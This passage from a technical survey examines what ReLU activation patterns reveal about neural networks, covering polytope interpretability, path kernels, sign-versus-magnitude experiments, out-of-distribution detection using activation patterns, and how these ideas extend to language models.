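The weighted division follows the class boundary perfectly in both cases, but these are only two networks with two inputs each. The number of regions was probably small, since four errors in 21 regions would give 19.05%. The weights also include information about where the data lie. A gap separates the classes in both datasets, and similar graph methods can find the two classes from the points without a network. Applying the same method to an untrained network would show how much of the match comes from training. Bosca and colleagues have not proved that the weighted division approximates the best cut. Building the graph also requires listing the regions, which is impractical for images.

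### Regions or directions

These methods use regions to describe a network's output. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) makes the more ambitious proposal that groups of regions are the right units for describing what happens inside the network. It contrasts this with the common view that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, the space of all possible outputs of a layer. On that view, a vector's direction determines which feature is present and its length determines how strongly.

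They point out two difficulties. A layer may represent more features than it has neurons, so some directions must overlap and can have several unrelated meanings. Scaling up a layer's activations without changing their direction can also switch later neurons on or off and change the network's answer. When they scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network eventually classified it as a cheetah.

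A polytope here means an activation region for the layers that follow. Within one polytope, the network is linear and directions keep their meaning. Neighbouring polytopes differ only in whether one neuron is active, so they usually have similar linear functions. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes that transform their inputs in similar ways. They tested three predictions.

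The first prediction was that polytope groups would have a single meaning even where directions have several. Clusters of activation patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model, mostly had one meaning each. For example, one cluster contained "http" and "https". But directions that a standard factorization method extracted from the same layer also mostly had one meaning, so this result does not favor polytopes over directions.

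The second prediction was that more boundaries would lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The test measured the Hamming distance between two images' activation patterns in InceptionV1, an image classifier, divided by the ordinary distance between their activations. This ratio was slightly lower for pairs of the same class, and the difference grew in layers closer to the output.

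The third prediction was that scaling an activation would change the predicted class where boundaries were dense. The evidence was mixed. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and zero, but many class changes happened when the activation was scaled up, where there were few boundaries. Black and colleagues conclude that boundaries mark at most the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

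Every ReLU network has polytopes, including one with random weights, so their existence can't show that they are meaningful. The paper's best evidence that they are is a comparison with an untrained InceptionV1, in which boundaries were no sparser within classes than between them. Training must therefore have changed how boundaries and activations lie relative to each other.

However, training may not have moved the boundaries into meaningful places. With random neurons, the θ/π formula gives a ratio of 0.33 for two activations of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart (1/3 divided by a straight-line distance of 1) and 0.35 for two that are 90 degrees apart (1/2 divided by about 1.41). So even random boundaries appear about 6% denser between the pair that is further apart. If training only brought images of the same class closer together in the earlier layers, a small difference like the one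 in the paper could appear even if the later layers learned nothing. A better control would keep the trained early layers and randomize the layers that define the polytopes.

Another objection is that transformers rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer. This preserves direction but can move an activation into a different polytope, so the network should tend to store information in directions. Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable, but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through zero, as in network A, rescaling an activation never moves it into another polytope, so polytopes behave like directions. On this account, polytopes matter only for explaining what a purely linear description can't.

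Black and colleagues say they are not sure whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The most serious drawback is that clusters do not break down into parts. If a layer represents 20 independent yes-or-no features, 20 directions can describe every combination, but clustering would need more than a million clusters, one for each combination. Black and colleagues suggest looking for components within the patterns, several of which could be present at once.

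## What patterns keep and what magnitudes add

An activation pattern shows which region an input is in, and the magnitudes show where in that region it lies. It is hard to measure how much of what a network has learned is in the pattern and how much is in the magnitudes, because a pattern can be enough to predict the network's answer even if the network needed magnitudes to compute the pattern.

### Paths through a network

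Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, separate on/off states from weights by following paths. A path starts at one input value, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Its activity is the product of its neurons' states, so it is 1 if they are all on and 0 otherwise. Its value is the product of the weights along it. In a ReLU network without biases, the output is the sum, over all paths, of

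(input value × activity) × path value.

The part in brackets is the path feature, so the output is the inner product of a list of path features and a list of path values. The hidden neurons of network A have no biases, and for the input (0.9, 0.1) only neuron 1 is on:

| Path | Path feature | Path value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → neuron 1 → output | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| x₂ → neuron 1 → output | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
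| x₁ → neuron 2 → output | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x₂ → neuron 2 → output | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.8, which is A's score for this input.

In a network with several hidden layers, a path is active only if its neuron in every hidden layer is active, much as a branch of a decision tree applies only if every condition along it holds. The network adds up the contributions of all its paths. One of the paper's MNIST networks, with four hidden layers of 128 neurons, has about 210 billion paths to each output. Only about 150,000 weights determine all the path values, so training can't adjust each path separately.

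The path kernel measures how similar two inputs are by taking the inner product of their path features. In a fully connected network, this equals the dot product of the inputs times the number of paths from any one input value that are active for both. To get that number, count the neurons in each layer that are on for both inputs and multiply the counts. If two inputs share 64 active neurons in each of four layers, they share 64⁴ paths per input value, and halving the overlap in every layer divides the number of paths by 16. Unlike Hamming distance, the path kernel does not count neurons that are off for both inputs as a similarity.

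Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that, in an idealized case, training the weights is equivalent to a kernel method that uses the path kernel, up to a constant factor. A kernel method predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples, and here the path kernel is the measure of similarity. The proof holds the on/off states fixed, assumes that the starting weights are random and independent of those states, and lets the layers become infinitely wide.

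### Keeping the states and replacing the weights

If the states hold most of what a network has learned, it should be possible to throw away the weights and learn new ones. Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested this with two networks of the same shape:

1. Train an ordinary ReLU network and freeze it.
2. Give the second network new random weights.
3. For each image, multiply every pre-activation in the second network by the state, 1 or 0, of the matching neuron in the frozen network.
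4. Train only the second network's weights, on the same images and labels.

For comparison, they also took the states from a frozen, untrained network. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs. The last column gives the share of the accuracy gap between random states and the ordinary network that is closed by learned states.

| Network and dataset | Training method | Random states | Learned states | Ordinary network | Share of gap closed |
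|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 95.85% | 97.10% | 97.85% | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adam | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% | 85% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% | 51% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 64.86% | 71.40% | 72.43% | 86% |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 67.36% | 78.52% | 78.90% | 97% |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% | 95% |

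Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the states store almost all the useful information. This fits the last two rows, but in one of the other networks the learned states closed only half the gap. Even random states reach 67% on CIFAR-10, so much of the accuracy comes from training the weights on whatever states are available.

When the researchers took states from six points in the training of the network with average pooling, accuracy rose from about 72% with states from after 10 epochs to 79.43% with states from after 60. An infinitely wide version of this network, whose states effectively don't adapt during training, reaches 77.43%. The flip counts described earlier suggest that patterns change little late in training, but here the late changes still raised accuracy by about seven percentage points.

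The opposite experiment is to train the states and leave the weights at their random starting values. *Deep Gated Networks* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this method, compared with 71% for a similar ReLU network and 39% for a network with no activation functions. The states could take values between 0 and 1, so they may have carried some information about magnitude.

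None of this shows that a network can do without magnitudes, because the second network still passes real numbers between layers and receives the image as well as the states. Path features also contain the input values. For network A, the inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) have the same pattern but different path features, so a network that kept A's states and learned new weights could still tell them apart.

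A later experiment removed this second source of information by feeding the second network a constant 1 in place of the image. The image could then affect the answer only through the states, so if these are strictly on or off, the answer depends only on the activation pattern. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) reports that performance did not degrade, which is the best evidence from this line of work that patterns can be enough. When the two networks train together, however, a sigmoid replaces the on/off step, so the caveat about values between 0 and 1 applies again.

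The frozen version also leaves out how the states change along with the weights in ordinary training. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks* (2022) points out that a network with frozen states starts out identical to the ReLU network it came from but diverges from it as training continues. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) prevent this divergence by requiring a network of linear parts, switched on and off by external signals, to match a ReLU network's output at every moment of training. Copying every neuron's state would always achieve this but explain little, so they look for as few distinct patterns as possible.

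They show this on four points whose first two coordinates form an exclusive-or problem and whose third separates the classes by a gap of 2Δ. When Δ is large, two on/off patterns, one for each class, reproduce the training of a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons. When Δ is small, it takes four, one for each point. The change comes at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82, below which the four-pattern solution is faster to learn. However, the task is tiny, and the researchers chose the patterns by hand.

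### Replacing outputs with on and off

In the experiment described earlier, Jung and colleagues replaced one layer's outputs with on/off values but did not retrain the network. The later layers could not adapt to the new values, so the results are a lower bound on how much information the on/off states contain. Such a bound can be well below the actual amount, since retraining produced a large gain in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

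The test may also keep more magnitude than it seems to. Jung and colleagues multiply the on/off values by a constant to preserve the layer's total output, but their formula does not make clear whether they compute this constant once for the dataset or separately for each image. In network A, with one constant for the inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), neuron 1 would output 0.5 for both, and A could no longer distinguish them. With a separate constant for each input, it would output 0.8 and 0.2, as before. Even with separate constants, a wide layer would lose much more than A does, but it would still keep its average magnitude.

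The magnitude of a neuron's output might simply reflect how many active paths lead to that neuron, in which case the states of earlier layers would already determine it. To test this, Jung and colleagues replaced each output with its number of active paths. This preserved more accuracy than on/off values on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They describe path counts and the size of pre-activations as highly correlated on MNIST, but the rank correlation was 0.40 in one layer and below 0.1 in the other four. On CIFAR-10, it was close to zero in every layer. Path counts are therefore a poor substitute for magnitudes, probably because they ignore the weights.

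The on/off states of the last convolutional layer located objects at least as well as the real outputs. The researchers put four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and used a standard method to make a heat map of the regions that supported each class. Depending on the network, the hottest tile was the correct one in 97.2% to 97.7% of cases with on/off states and 95.9% to 97.0% with real outputs. Real outputs did better in a second test, which ranked the pixels of a single photograph by importance.

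### Splitting a score into signs and magnitudes

*The Sign Code* splits the output of a trained network exactly, without replacing anything. Let Sⱼ be the sign of neuron j in the last hidden layer, with −1 for an off ReLU, and let Mⱼ be its magnitude. The score for class c is

f_c = Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ Mⱼ + b_c.

Let μⱼ(s) be the average magnitude of neuron j over all inputs for which its sign is s. Writing each Mⱼ as μⱼ(Sⱼ) plus the difference Mⱼ − μⱼ(Sⱼ) gives

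f_c = [Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ μⱼ(Sⱼ) + b_c] + Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ (Mⱼ − μⱼ(Sⱼ)).

The bracket is the sign-only score, which is the same for all inputs with the same pattern in that layer, and the rest is the residual. The split is exact for any μⱼ, but the average gives the smallest squared error of any guess based only on the neuron's sign.

Suppose a dataset contains the inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) equally often. In network A, neuron 1 is on for both, with magnitudes of 0.8 and 0.2, so its average magnitude is 0.5. A's answer is "positive" when its score is above the threshold of 0.5.

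| Input | Score minus 0.5 | Sign-only score | Residual | A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | positive |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | negative |

The sign-only score is zero for both inputs, so the residual determines both answers. In network B, neuron 1 outputs 0.3 for the first input and is off for the second. Its average magnitude when on is 0.3, so both residuals are zero and the signs alone determine B's answers.

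The averages depend on the data. If 90% of the inputs to A are (0.9, 0.1), neuron 1's average magnitude rises to 0.74 and the sign-only score to 0.24. The sign-only version then predicts "positive" every time and agrees with A on 90% of inputs, although it still gives both inputs the same score.

### When the signs are enough

The sign-only version can disagree with the network only if the residual is large enough to overturn the sign-only choice. *The Sign Code* turns this into a bound. For a given input, the sign-only margin is the difference between the sign-only scores of the class the network chose and a rival class. For each rival, r is the root mean square of the corresponding difference in residuals, taken over all inputs that have the same pattern and get the same answer from the network. Z is the smallest value, across all rivals, of the margin's absolute value divided by r.

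By Markov's inequality, the probability that the squared residual reaches the squared margin is at most 1/Z². With C classes there are C − 1 rivals, so the network and its sign-only version disagree on at most a share

(C − 1) × E[1/Z²]

of inputs, where E is the average over inputs. With ten classes and the same Z for every input, this is 9/Z². A share can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound says nothing unless Z is above 3. At Z = 10 it guarantees at least 91% agreement.

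The bound is loose on the 90/10 dataset for network A. For (0.9, 0.1), the residual is 0.06 and Z is 0.24/0.06 = 4. For (0.6, 0.4), the residual is −0.54 and Z is about 0.44. With two classes, the bound is 0.9/4² + 0.1/0.44², or about 56%, whereas the actual disagreement is 10%. The median Z is 4, but the 10% of inputs with a low Z account for most of the bound.

This matters because the paper reports median values of Z. The table gives them for fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10.

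| Neurons per layer | SiLU, 6 layers | SiLU, 12 layers | tanh, 6 layers | tanh, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 4 | about 6 | about 0.6 | about 0.5 |
| 256 | about 5 | about 9 | about 0.6 | about 0.5 |
| 1,024 | about 7 | about 10 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| 4,096 | about 9 | about 10 | about 0.5 | about 0.4 |

All the SiLU medians are above 3, but a minority of inputs with a low Z could still make the bound useless. The values are also estimates, because calculating r exactly would require many inputs with identical patterns, which wide layers rarely produce. To estimate r, the researchers treated the neurons' deviations from their averages as uncorrelated.

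*The Sign Code* explains why width should help. If each neuron favors the chosen class by a similar amount on average, the margin grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If their deviations are mostly independent, the residual grows only with the square root of that number, so Z should also grow with the square root of the width. Going from 64 to 4,096 neurons would then multiply Z by eight, but in the table it roughly doubles. One reason may be that deviations are more strongly correlated in wide layers, which the paper reports for layers of 512 neurons or more. Neurons in wider layers may also favor the chosen class less strongly.

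Direct measurements of agreement are more convincing than the bound. In SiLU networks trained on SVHN, the sign-only version matched the network's answer on fewer than 35% of test images when there was one hidden layer, whatever its width. With at least six layers of 64 or more neurons, it matched on more than 90%. These figures measure fidelity to the network, unlike the nearest-neighbour accuracies on signs reported earlier. Depth evidently matters more than width. A network with one hidden layer, like network A, has no later layer that could turn a difference in magnitude into a difference in state.

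The bound is useless for tanh networks, since a Z of 0.5 gives 36. A low Z means only that the bound can't rule out reliance on magnitudes, not that these networks rely on them.

### Flipping signs and randomizing magnitudes

The researchers also damaged signs and magnitudes separately in trained networks. They used fully connected networks on SVHN and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each with ReLU, SiLU, GELU and tanh.

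The sign test reversed the sign of the outputs from a random share of the neurons in every hidden layer, kept their magnitudes, and passed the changed outputs through the rest of the network. Reversing 20% of the neurons was enough to lower accuracy to around 10%, the level of guessing, for all eight combinations.

The magnitude test first records the original sign of every neuron. It then replaces magnitudes with the absolute values of random draws from a standard Gaussian distribution and restores the recorded signs at every layer. The table shows the results of replacing every magnitude.

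| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all four activation functions | 93–95% accuracy |
| Fully connected, tanh | loses about 2 points |
| Fully connected, SiLU | loses about 32 points |
| Fully connected, GELU | loses about 34 points |
| Fully connected, ReLU | loses about 36 points |

The two tests are not equally severe, so the contrast between their results is less decisive than it looks. The magnitude test restores the original signs at every layer, and the network needed magnitudes to compute those signs. Suppose network A had a second hidden layer with one neuron, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.5), where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the first two neurons. This neuron is on for (0.9, 0.1) and off for (0.6, 0.4) because the first layer's magnitudes differ. If a random magnitude replaces h₁ and nothing restores the signs, the new neuron is on about 62% of the time for either input, so it no longer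 indicates the class. Restoring its original sign recovers the correct class, however much the test has changed the first layer's magnitudes.

When the magnitudes in every layer are randomized, the changes to earlier layers have no effect, because the output layer receives the original signs of the last hidden layer multiplied by random numbers either way. The experiment therefore tests only the last hidden layer. The result for that layer is still impressive, and it agrees with the high fidelity of the sign-only version in deep networks.

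In the sign test, by contrast, errors accumulate across layers. If 20% of the last hidden layer's outputs change sign at random, their average contribution to each class score shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its original size. In a wide layer, the correct class would usually still have the highest score. A fall to chance accuracy must therefore come mostly from earlier layers, where each error can change both the signs and the magnitudes of later layers' outputs.

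The researchers say the asymmetry between the two tests is deliberate. If the altered magnitudes could affect later layers, they would flip signs there, and the test would no longer isolate magnitudes. They argue that the sign test needs no such correction because reversing a neuron's sign leaves its magnitude unchanged, but they acknowledge that magnitudes in later layers can change. They also say the magnitude test measures what remains of the computation when the signs are held fixed, not whether the network could recover the signs by itself. If so, the result shows that magnitudes add little once the signs are known, which is a weaker claim than that the network computes with signs alone. The comparison would be fairer if both tests damaged only the last hidden layer, or if both let the damage spread.

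Both tests also produce outputs too low for ReLU, GELU and SiLU, which never go below about −0.28, although tanh routinely does. Reversing the sign of a ReLU neuron that outputs 2 gives −2, whereas switching it off would give 0. A neuron that is off stays at 0, so the sign test never switches on a neuron in a ReLU network. In the magnitude test, an off neuron has the sign −1, so if the researchers followed their formula literally, it outputs −0.8 on average.

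These impossible values could explain why the three functions lose similar amounts while tanh loses almost nothing. The researchers instead attribute the difference to the part of each function that is the same for z and −z, which signs can't represent. At z = 1, this part is 0.50 for ReLU, 0.34 for GELU, 0.23 for SiLU and 0 for tanh. The losses follow the same order, but SiLU loses nearly as much as ReLU even though its value is less than half as large. If the impossible values are responsible, the test overstates how much fully connected ReLU networks depend on magnitudes.

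For ResNets, the researchers credit the skip connections, which carry each block's input past its layers, but average pooling may matter more. Before its output layer, ResNet-18 averages each channel over all positions in the image. A channel that is on at 12 of 16 positions gives a higher average than one that is on at four, even if every magnitude is random. The output layer therefore receives a graded number for each channel instead of a single bit.

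*The Sign Code* covers only small image-classification tasks and leaves large models, language modelling and regression to future work. Regression, where the network outputs a number instead of a class, is the clearest case in which patterns can't be enough. *Deep Gated Networks* gives the example of doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases, which doubles the output but leaves the pattern unchanged. Any model given only the pattern must therefore predict the same number for both inputs.

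## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and finding subgroups within classes

A classifier assigns a class to every input, even those that belong to none of its classes, and its probabilities do not reliably identify such inputs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on MNIST digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned a digit a probability of at least 95%. Activation patterns offer another check, because inputs with the same predicted class can have very different patterns.

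### A monitor for new patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, check each new pattern against those of the training data:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again and record their patterns in a layer near the output.
2. Store each pattern under its class, leaving out images that the network misclassifies.
3. Choose a distance γ, measured in neurons.
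4. For a new input, look up the patterns stored for the predicted class. If every one of them differs from the new pattern in more than γ neurons, raise a warning.

Suppose a class has one stored pattern, 001. With γ = 0, the monitor accepts only 001. With γ = 1, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000, but still warns about 111, which differs in two neurons. With γ = 3, it is useless because it accepts every pattern and never warns.

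The table shows how γ affected a monitor on a 40-neuron layer of an MNIST network. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the network's error rate of 1.19%.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

At γ = 2, the monitor raises few false alarms but misses five out of six errors. For stop signs in a German traffic-sign dataset, a monitor on 21 neurons flagged 32.92% of images at γ = 0 and 4.58% at γ = 3. The network had misclassified just over half of the images flagged at γ = 3.

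These tests measure how well the monitor finds mistakes on ordinary images, not how well it detects unfamiliar ones. A warning means that no correctly classified training image of that class had a similar pattern, but in a wide layer, that may be true of many ordinary images.

The monitor also can't detect unusual magnitudes. If network B's training set is the three inputs from the first section, its monitor stores every pattern that B can produce, so it never raises a warning, even for the input (100, 0). *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records the range of each neuron's values in training. Neuron 1 of network B ranged from 0 to 0.3, and (100, 0) gives 99.5, so this monitor would raise a warning. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals its value is in.

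### Tests on unfamiliar datasets

In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on images from other datasets. Their detector flags an input if the distance from its activation pattern to the nearest training pattern exceeds a threshold. In each test, they trained the network on one dataset, tuned the detector on a second and took the unfamiliar test images from a third, so the detector was not tuned on the images it had to flag.

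The table gives AUROC (the AUC used earlier) for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones with a VGG-16 network. Two of the other detectors use real-valued outputs. Mahalanobis measures the distance to the nearest class average, allowing for how the outputs vary together, and ODIN uses adjusted class probabilities. The last column shows results for a nearest-neighbour detector that doesn't use the network.

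| Training dataset | Binary patterns | Mahalanobis | ODIN | Without the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.4% | 98.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.6% | 88.7% | 91.5% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 68.2% | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| STL-10 | 95.2% | 91.0% | 89.1% | 66.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% | 84.3% | 74.9% | 49.2% |
| Average over all tests | 91.4% | 88.4% | 86.5% | 79.6% |

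Binary patterns had the best average, but both real-valued detectors beat them on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-50, binary patterns averaged about the same as ODIN (85.7% against 85.6%).

The detector in the last column, which doesn't use the network, does about as well as the patterns on the first four datasets, so similarity already present in the images could explain those results. On STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the patterns do far better, so the network must be adding something. Only a test with an untrained copy of the network could show how much of that comes from training.

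For a convolutional layer, Olber and colleagues take each channel's highest value and set the bit to 1 if this value exceeds a chosen percentile. A channel can therefore be on and still get a 0, so the bits encode some information about magnitude, not simply whether the channel is on.

The detector's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of percentile. For one layer of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a detector using the 30th percentile was 83% accurate at separating clothing from MNIST digits and 67% accurate at separating it from random noise (Olber et al., 2023, supplementary material). With the 90th percentile, the figures were 64% and 79%. Someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect therefore can't choose the best percentile in advance.

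### Combining patterns with ranges

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses activation patterns to group the training data and activation magnitudes to score new inputs. In a fully connected network, the method divides each class into groups with similar activation patterns and records the range of each neuron's activations within each group. For a new input, it counts the neurons outside their range for each group in the predicted class, and the lowest count is the score. An input that has 12 neurons out of range for one group and 3 for the only other group scores 3.

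In convolutional networks, the groups depend on the fraction of positions at which each channel is on. The ranges cover this fraction, each channel's lowest and highest pre-activation, and the last hidden layer. The version that works best overall averages the scores over all classes, weighting each class by the probability the network assigns it.

The table shows false-alarm rates, which are the share of familiar images that each detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. For CIFAR-10, the "far" images include digits and textures, and the "near" ones are small photographs of other objects. ASH modifies a layer's activations before scoring the input.

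| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 31.7% | 48.2% | 51.5% | 65.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 32.2% | 49.9% | 62.9% | 85.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, real values | 24.3% | 34.0% | 34.1% | 70.9% |
| ASH | 79.0% | 86.8% | 19.5% | 63.3% |
| Ranges, averaged over classes | 20.1% | 34.0% | 22.4% | 66.2% |

The range method is at or close to the best in every column, while ASH does well on ImageNet and very badly on CIFAR-10. But the range method's false alarm rates are still too high for most applications. At best, it flags one familiar image in five, and on near images from ImageNet it flags two in three.

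Yahiaoui and colleagues also tried each kind of range separately. Ranges for the fraction of positions that are on gave the best AUROC for far images on CIFAR-10, 95.8%, compared with 93.3% for the highest pre-activations. For near images on CIFAR-100, these ranges gave the worst AUROC, 72.1%, while ranges for the last hidden layer's real values gave 79.6%. On/off information evidently works well for detecting images that look very different, but subtler cases require magnitudes.

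*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that familiar images are much more likely than unfamiliar ones to produce a few very strong responses within a channel, a difference that on/off bits miss. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) combines each neuron's output with its influence on the network's answer, and the resulting detector beat 21 earlier methods on three benchmarks.

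The choice of layer affects whether a detector relies on the features that the network learned for telling classes apart. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added earlier layers to the last hidden layer, AUROC for far images on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.5% to 95.5%, but for near images on CIFAR-100 it fell from 79.6% to 76.2%. Early layers respond mostly to colors, edges and textures, so they can help detect an image with an unusual appearance. To be detected, an unfamiliar animal photographed like a familiar one has to differ in the features that distinguish classes.

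### Groups inside and across classes

Clustering can also reveal structure that the labels don't capture. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) average each channel over all positions and divide the result by its largest absolute value in the dataset. They then apply HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups, determines their number from the data and leaves isolated images out.

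Some groups were parts of a class. In the first layer of an MNIST network, left-leaning, right-leaning and upright 1s formed separate groups. Other groups contained images from several classes. In a CIFAR-10 network, dog photographs belonged to a group of animals in the first layer and a group of animal heads in the second. Their group in the output layer also contained a bird and a horse that the network had mistaken for dogs.

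One group of activations in a late layer of an ImageNet network corresponded to people holding fish. Almost all the training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding one, so the network may have learned to recognize the scene instead of the fish. Removing the person from such photographs and checking whether the network's classification changes would test this.

The clustering uses real values, so these groups are not activation patterns in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. Two inputs with identical bits, such as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) in network A, can fall into different groups. A group can also span many activation regions, so its members may not share a linear function, and there may be no partial pattern that describes it.

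Real values also make the result depend on scale. If one image produces an extreme value in a channel, dividing by that value shrinks the differences between all the other images. How each channel is summarized matters too. When Bäuerle and colleagues used each channel's maximum instead of its average, images with an artificial white background ended up in the same group as images that merely contained bright areas.

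For most of the groups, eight machine-learning practitioners chose similar names. This shows that people can recognize the groups, but not that the network uses them. Training may not have created the groups either. The slant of a handwritten 1 is visible in the pixels, and the random filters of an untrained first layer would probably separate left-leaning 1s from right-leaning ones. Groups of animals with varied colors and poses would be harder to explain this way.

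### Training examples as explanations

A doctor using a classifier may want to see earlier cases that the network treats like the current one. Stano and colleagues designed the code described earlier, which uses several bits per neuron, to retrieve such cases from the predicted class.

To test it, they built two classes from brain scans of healthy people. Each class had several subtypes, which differed in which brain areas contained an artificial texture. The network learned only to tell the two classes apart. A retrieved scan of the same subtype as the new one added 1/2 to the score if it was the nearest, 1/4 if it was the second nearest, and so on. Perfect retrieval would score close to 1, while random choices within the class would average about 0.5 with two subtypes and 0.25 with four.

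With two subtypes per class, the scores were between 0.87 and 0.94 at all three layers tested. With four subtypes, they rose from about 0.45 at the second convolutional layer to 0.70 at the sixth. The codes therefore contained information that the labels did not. The textures were already in the images, so similarity between inputs may explain the good results at the second layer. The improvement with depth for four subtypes suggests that learned features helped.

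Stano and colleagues think retrieval was weaker with four subtypes because the network processed different subtypes in similar ways. Heat maps of important areas support this explanation, since subtypes formed clearer clusters when the network relied on their textures. But the researchers examined only one scan per subtype, and the code could also have lost some of the differences. Treating subtypes alike is not a mistake if the network can still tell the classes apart.

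The network misclassified only one of the 145 test scans, so the experiment provides little evidence about actual mistakes. The method also retrieves examples only from the predicted class. If the prediction is wrong, all the examples come from the wrong class, and they could make the error look convincing.

Searching the patterns of all classes would be more informative. Suppose a network classifies a four as a nine. If the nearest training images are nines, the user can see what the network confused it with. If the nearest images are fours, the pattern still resembles the right class, and the error probably comes from activation magnitudes or later layers.

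### Counting occupied regions

Patterns are also useful for comparing whole networks. In *ReLU Code Space*, Shepeleva, Zellinger and colleagues (2020) propose measuring a network's quality by the number of regions that contain training examples, in addition to its accuracy. They trained a VGG16 network on MNIST twice, with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01. The final accuracies were indistinguishable, but the number of regions containing correctly classified images changed differently during training. The images and the random seed were the same, so the difference must come from how the networks learned.

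It may not indicate quality, because networks A and B classify every input identically, but the three inputs in the first section occupy two regions in A and three in B.

It is also unclear whether a high count is good or bad. Shepeleva and colleagues cite earlier work that links fewer, larger regions to greater robustness. However, *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* found that longer training produced more distinct patterns and made simple classifiers more accurate on them. The count would be a useful measure only if it predicted something that accuracy doesn't, such as robustness to altered images, across many networks. The coverage measure of Liu and colleagues has more support of this kind, because it correlates with generalization in tests on several architectures and datasets, but it also uses the size of each neuron's output.

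## Activation patterns in language models

Most of the networks described so far process one image or one row of data at a time. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through the same series of layers. Every token therefore has its own activation pattern in every layer. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, produces 36,864 bits per token, or about 38 million for a text of 1,024 tokens.

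### What a pattern no longer determines

The neurons are in the feed-forward part of each layer. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth function, so their on/off states don't determine a linear function. Many newer models, including Llama 3.1, use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and outputs SiLU(g) × u. If g is 2 and u is −3, the output is 1.76 × (−3), or about −5.3. If g is −2 and u is still −3, the output is −0.24 × (−3), or about 0.7. The sign of g shows whether the gate is open, but the sign of the output also depends on the sign of u, which takes a second bit to record.

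Two texts could have identical feed-forward patterns throughout and still pass through different linear functions, because normalization and attention also depend on the input. In Llama 3.1, normalization divides a token's list of numbers by their root mean square, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) are scaled by different amounts and both become (0.85, 1.13). Attention mixes tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens themselves.

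In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) approximate Llama 3.1 around a single text by freezing three things at their values for that text: the number that normalization divides by, the sigmoid inside SiLU, and the attention weights. The product of g and u is still not linear, because doubling a neuron's input doubles both g and u and quadruples their product. They therefore halve the gradient at the product to make the neurons' contributions add up correctly. The frozen values are real numbers that vary from text to text, and a list of bits doesn't contain them. The exact regions, trees and proofs available for ReLU networks therefore don't carry over, although a downstream learner can still use the bits.

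### Switching neurons in GPT-2

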